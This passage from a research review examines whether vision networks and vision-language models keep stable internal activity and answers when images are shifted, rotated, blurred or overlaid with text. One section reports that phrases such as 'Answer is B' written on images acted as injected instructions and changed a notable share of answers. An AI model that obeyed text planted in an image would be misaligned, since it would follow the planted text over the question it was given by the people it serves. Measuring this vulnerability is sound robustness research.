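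Biscione and Bowers's networks are a partial counterexample, because they usually matched a new object to its own shifted or resized version. But that test measured whether a chair still resembled itself, not whether it was still more like a sofa than like a guitar, so a network could pass it and still score poorly on consistency.

Jang and colleagues wonder whether recurrent processing, in which later activity feeds back into earlier steps, might help networks become invariant to rotation, because people seem to use it to rotate objects mentally. The evidence so far is not encouraging. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam included some recurrent networks among the 14 they studied, and consistency didn't increase in those either. However, they tested changes in position and size, not rotation. In the aeroplane experiments by Cooper and colleagues, a network with feedback succeeded and failed on much the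 same orientations as the other networks.

### Using different features in different views

A network may also recognise an object from different sets of features in different views. In *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network and beyond*, Muratore, Alemi and Zoccolan (2025) looked for this by comparing the network VGG-16 with rats. In earlier experiments, rats had learned to tell objects apart despite changes in size, position and rotation. Researchers then covered random parts of the objects, or altered their shapes, to find out which features the rats relied on.

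Muratore and colleagues repeated the procedure on VGG-16. They blurred the images and added noise to match a rat's eyesight, and shifted and tilted them to imitate its head movements. They then trained a simple readout on each layer to classify the objects, and worked out which features pushed its output in each direction.

The middle layers of the network accounted well for the rats' accuracy in recognising resized, shifted and rotated objects. But the rats relied on the same features across these changes more consistently than the network did. The two therefore reached similar accuracy with different strategies, with the network depending more on features that were useful only in some views.

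This evidence is behavioural: it shows which parts of an image affect the network's answer, but not which neurons represent those parts. It also depends on readouts that the team trained for the purpose, and a different readout of the same layer might have used more stable features. Still, a network that relies on an object's outline in one view and its surface markings in another needs examples of both views to learn which features to use. It could be robust for every object it had seen in both views but not for a new one.

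## Do vision-language models that keep their answers also keep their internal activity?

A vision-language model takes an image and text, such as a question about the image, and replies in text. Its vision encoder turns the image into a grid of activity patterns, one for each small patch, and its language model processes these together with the text.

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found that a vision-language model's answer often stays the same while its internal activity changes. Their paper, *Same Answer, Different Representations*, is the most direct study of this drift in these models. The change was small for ordinary transformations such as shifts, and by far the largest when they wrote text on the images.

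### Answers and drift in the same model

Wani and colleagues tested eight models from three families, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma-3, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Most of the questions came from SEEDBench, a collection of multiple-choice questions about photographs. The team counted the option to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

They then altered each image in at least 24 ways. They shifted it sideways by up to 16 pixels, cropped or padded its edges, rescaled it, rotated it by 30 degrees in either direction, or wrote a phrase such as "Answer is B" on it. They recorded whether the answer changed and measured representation drift, the distance between the activity in the language model's last layer for the original image and for the altered one. They divided this by the average distance between unrelated images, much as the whole-layer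 scores for image classifiers do. A drift of 100 per cent means the alteration moves the activity as far as switching to an unrelated image.

These are the results for the Qwen3-VL model with 2 billion parameters:

| Alteration | Trials in which the answer changed (%) | Drift, cosine distance (%) | Drift, Euclidean distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2 | 4.1 | 11 |
| Crop or pad | 6.5 | 4.6 | 12 |
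| Rescale | 7.9 | 4.8 | 13 |
| Rotation | 12.2 | 8.8 | 24 |
| Text overlay | 19.2 | 77.7 | 83 |

Both drift columns measure the same activity. Cosine distance grows with the square of a small change in direction, so it makes small drifts look even smaller.

Averaged over all the images, the alterations that moved the internal activity further also changed more answers. But neither measure can replace the other. The answer stayed the same under about 81 per cent of the text overlays, although these moved the activity, on average, more than three-quarters of the way to that of an unrelated image. Shifting an image moved the activity by only 4.1 per cent but changed the answer in about one trial in 16, which can happen when the margin between two options is small.

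The answer changed for 37.6 per cent of the images under at least one alteration. If the changes had been spread randomly across images, more than 80 per cent would have been affected, so a minority of images must account for most of the changes.

Some of the changed answers may have been reasonable, because rotating an image can change the right answer to a question about position. To check this, the team also tested alterations that leave every object in place, using 100 photographs from another collection. Blurring changed 8.0 per cent of the answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4 per cent, so the instability isn't limited to questions about position.

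### Drift when the answer stays the same

The drift figures are averages over all trials, including those in which the answer changed. Wani and colleagues' main claim is about unchanged answers, but they give no separate figure for them. This hardly matters for shifts, because about 94 per cent of the answers stayed the same.

Changed answers matter more for text overlays, but they are unlikely to explain all of the drift. Even if the trials with changed answers had an average drift of 200 per cent, twice the distance between unrelated images, the other trials would need to average about 49 per cent to produce the overall figure of 77.7 per cent.

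A more serious problem is that the 77.7 per cent comes from activity averaged over the words of answers the model wrote freely. If the model writes "a red car" for the original photograph and "the car is red" for the altered one, its activity will differ partly because the wording does. The team recorded changes of answer separately, by scoring the fixed options, so a trial can count as unchanged even if the model's written answer was completely different.

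Wani and colleagues acknowledge that wording adds variability and base their conclusions on other measurements. One measures the activity at the end of the multiple-choice prompt, before the model has written anything. The average cosine distance there was 0.005 for shifts, 0.024 for rotations and 0.082 for text overlays, which still had by far the largest effect. But the team compared this model's drift with the distance between unrelated images only for the freely written answers, so we can't tell whether 0.082 is large for activity at the end of the prompt.

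The 77.7 per cent also isn't typical of other models. When the two Gemma-3 models wrote free-form answers, the drift from text overlays was 9 to 32 per cent of the distance between unrelated images, depending on the model, questions and prompt.

The appendices contain indirect evidence about unchanged answers. The team summed the squared differences in activity between neighbouring image patches, which shows how smoothly activity varies across the image. Text overlays lowered this sum by 33.9 on average across all trials and by 34.3 in trials where the answer changed, so it must have fallen by almost as much when the answer stayed the same. This shows that activity changed even when the answer didn't, but not how much it changed overall.

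*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) took several hundred examples and, for each, compared one alteration that changed the model's answer with one that didn't, measuring how much each changed the activity at every layer. The alterations that changed the answer had a larger effect on average. For altered images, however, the gap shrank in the last layers, where the researchers had expected it to be large. How much the activity changes therefore gives only some information about whether the answer will change.

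### Text as new content

A text overlay leaves the objects in a photograph unchanged but adds words that a vision-language model should be able to read. If its internal activity were exactly invariant to those words, the model couldn't report them. Large drift under text overlays is therefore not a failure in the way that large drift under a small shift of the image would be.

The meaning of the words also had a strong effect. Phrases such as "Answer is B" changed 19.2 per cent of the answers, random strings of similar length changed 6.4 per cent, and empty boxes changed 4.3 per cent. The phrases always named an option the model had not chosen, and Wani and colleagues interpret them as instructions inserted through the image. The shifts, crops and rotations are a fairer test of invariance. The drift in the 2-billion-parameter model stayed below 10 per cent by cosine distance for these changes.

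### Larger models were not steadier

Larger models answered more questions correctly, with one exception, but their answers were no more stable.

| Model and size (billions of parameters) | Accuracy on original images (%) | Answers changed by text overlays (%) | Images with at least one changed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 | 61.7 | 19.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 | 65.4 | 27.0 | 47.6 |
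| Qwen3-VL, 8 | 65.7 | 19.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 | 44.1 | 34.3 | 54.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 | 33.0 | 7.6 | 19.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 | 55.9 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3, 4 | 47.0 | 20.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma-3, 12 | 53.0 | 31.6 | 67.1 |

The clearest declines in stability are from 2 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3-VL and from 4 to 12 billion in Gemma-3. Some of the other comparisons are less informative. The largest Qwen3-VL model was less accurate than the smallest, which the team attributes to how they scored the options, and they don't rely on its results. The smallest LLaVA-OneVision model was only a little better than guessing among four options. A model that makes little use of the image will rarely change its answer when the image changes, so its stability isn't a sign of good vision.

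Other studies don't support a general rule that larger models are less stable. In an earlier Qwen family, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the larger model was more stable. Their alterations changed at least one answer for 52 per cent of images in the 3-billion-parameter model and 36 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a large set of tests with damaged images, concludes that robustness doesn't depend on the number of parameters and that each model family has its own weaknesses.

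Rosenfeld and colleagues also tested two older commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Shifting the image by up to 16 pixels changed at least one answer for 19 per cent of images with GPT-4o and 17 per cent with Gemini, about the same as for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They could measure only the commercial models' answers, because outside researchers don't have access to the models' internal activity.

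The evidence that drift grows with model size is weaker. For freely written answers on SEEDBench, shifting the image moved the activity by a cosine distance of 0.024 in the smaller Gemma-3 model and 0.033 in the larger one. But the distance between unrelated images also grew, from 0.229 to 0.314, so drift relative to that distance was 10.5 per cent in both models. From the smaller model to the larger, relative drift fell slightly for rotation, from 20 to 18 per cent, and rose for text overlays, from 18 to 21 per cent. The larger model's activity was mostly just more spread out, for different images as well as altered ones.

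Larger changes in internal activity can even be a sign that a model is making finer distinctions. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress*, asked models to choose between two captions for an image, then changed one caption and kept the image fixed. They analysed only cases in which the model picked the correct caption in both orders, and they measured its activity just before it answered. In Qwen3-VL models, a rival caption with a different meaning changed the activity more than a rewording did. The extra cosine distance was 0.019 in the 2-billion-parameter model, 0.068 in the 4-billion and 0.129 in the 8-billion.

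A model has to detect a difference in meaning to choose correctly, so this extra movement isn't a failure of invariance. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating it as fragility. Rewording is closer to a neutral transformation, and the movement it caused also grew with model size, from 0.006 to 0.065 and 0.136. But these figures come from a layer chosen separately for each model, and the study didn't divide them by a typical distance between unrelated inputs.

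### Which changes in activity affect the decision

In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) measured both drift and its effect on hazard decisions for the same 2,000 road photographs. Richards used CLIP, an image-and-caption model, to compare each photograph with captions describing hazards, such as a cyclist in the lane, and with harmless captions. The photograph's score was its similarity to the best-matching hazard caption minus its similarity to the best-matching harmless one, and a positive score counted as a hazard.

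In Richards's tests, the correlation between drift and the change in this score was 0.71 for JPEG compression, 0.46 for motion blur and 0.27 for covering part of the scene. JPEG compression shifted the internal activity considerably but changed only 10.8 per cent of the verdicts, while motion blur changed 24.2 per cent. Covering part of a road scene can hide a real hazard, so it isn't a neutral transformation either.

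CLIP's simple scoring also makes it possible to calculate how much damage a given drift could do. As long as the same two captions remain the best matches,

change in score ≤ L × drift,

where L is the distance between the model's activity for the two captions. Richards put L at between 0.70 and 1.10. In a plot of the results, however, even the largest changes in score appeared to be only 0.05 to 0.07 times the drift. Most of the drift was evidently in directions that hardly affect the comparison between the captions.

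An answer may also stay the same because it made little use of the image. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compared several stages of vision-language models on photographs with added noise, blur or snow. These changes affected the internal stages more than the final responses, so the responses appeared the most robust. It also found that visual information carries over poorly from the internal stages to the responses. If a response reflects little of the information in the vision encoder, damage to that information won't change the response much.

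Reducing drift can still improve accuracy. Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026), in *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, added small trainable modules to a vision transformer and left the rest of the network fixed. They trained the modules to make the activity for a damaged image resemble the activity for a less damaged version, and adjusted the strength of the correction during testing. On severely damaged photographs from 100 categories, accuracy rose by 13.3 percentage points to 74.9 per cent. This is evidence that drift helps cause the errors, but the training also made the network's outputs for the two versions more similar, so the smaller drift may not account for all of the improvement.

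### Tracing drift to a component

Wani and colleagues measured drift at the end of the language model but didn't trace its source. It could arise in the vision encoder, in the step that passes the image's activity to the language model, or in the language model's own layers. They describe their work as diagnostic and leave the tracing to future research.

Suitable methods already exist. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough noise to the activity the image produces to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time, much like the activity-swapping test for image classifiers. With noise this heavy, the test shows which components carry visual information, but not which ones cause the drift from a small shift or rotation.

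Which components matter may also depend on the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used a similar method on Qwen3-VL and two other models. For questions about relations between objects, information passed from the image's activity to the activity at the question's words, and then to the final position, where the model produces its answer. When the task was to recognise an object, the information didn't pass through the question's words. Drift at those words could therefore change the model's answer about how two objects are arranged without affecting its ability to name them.
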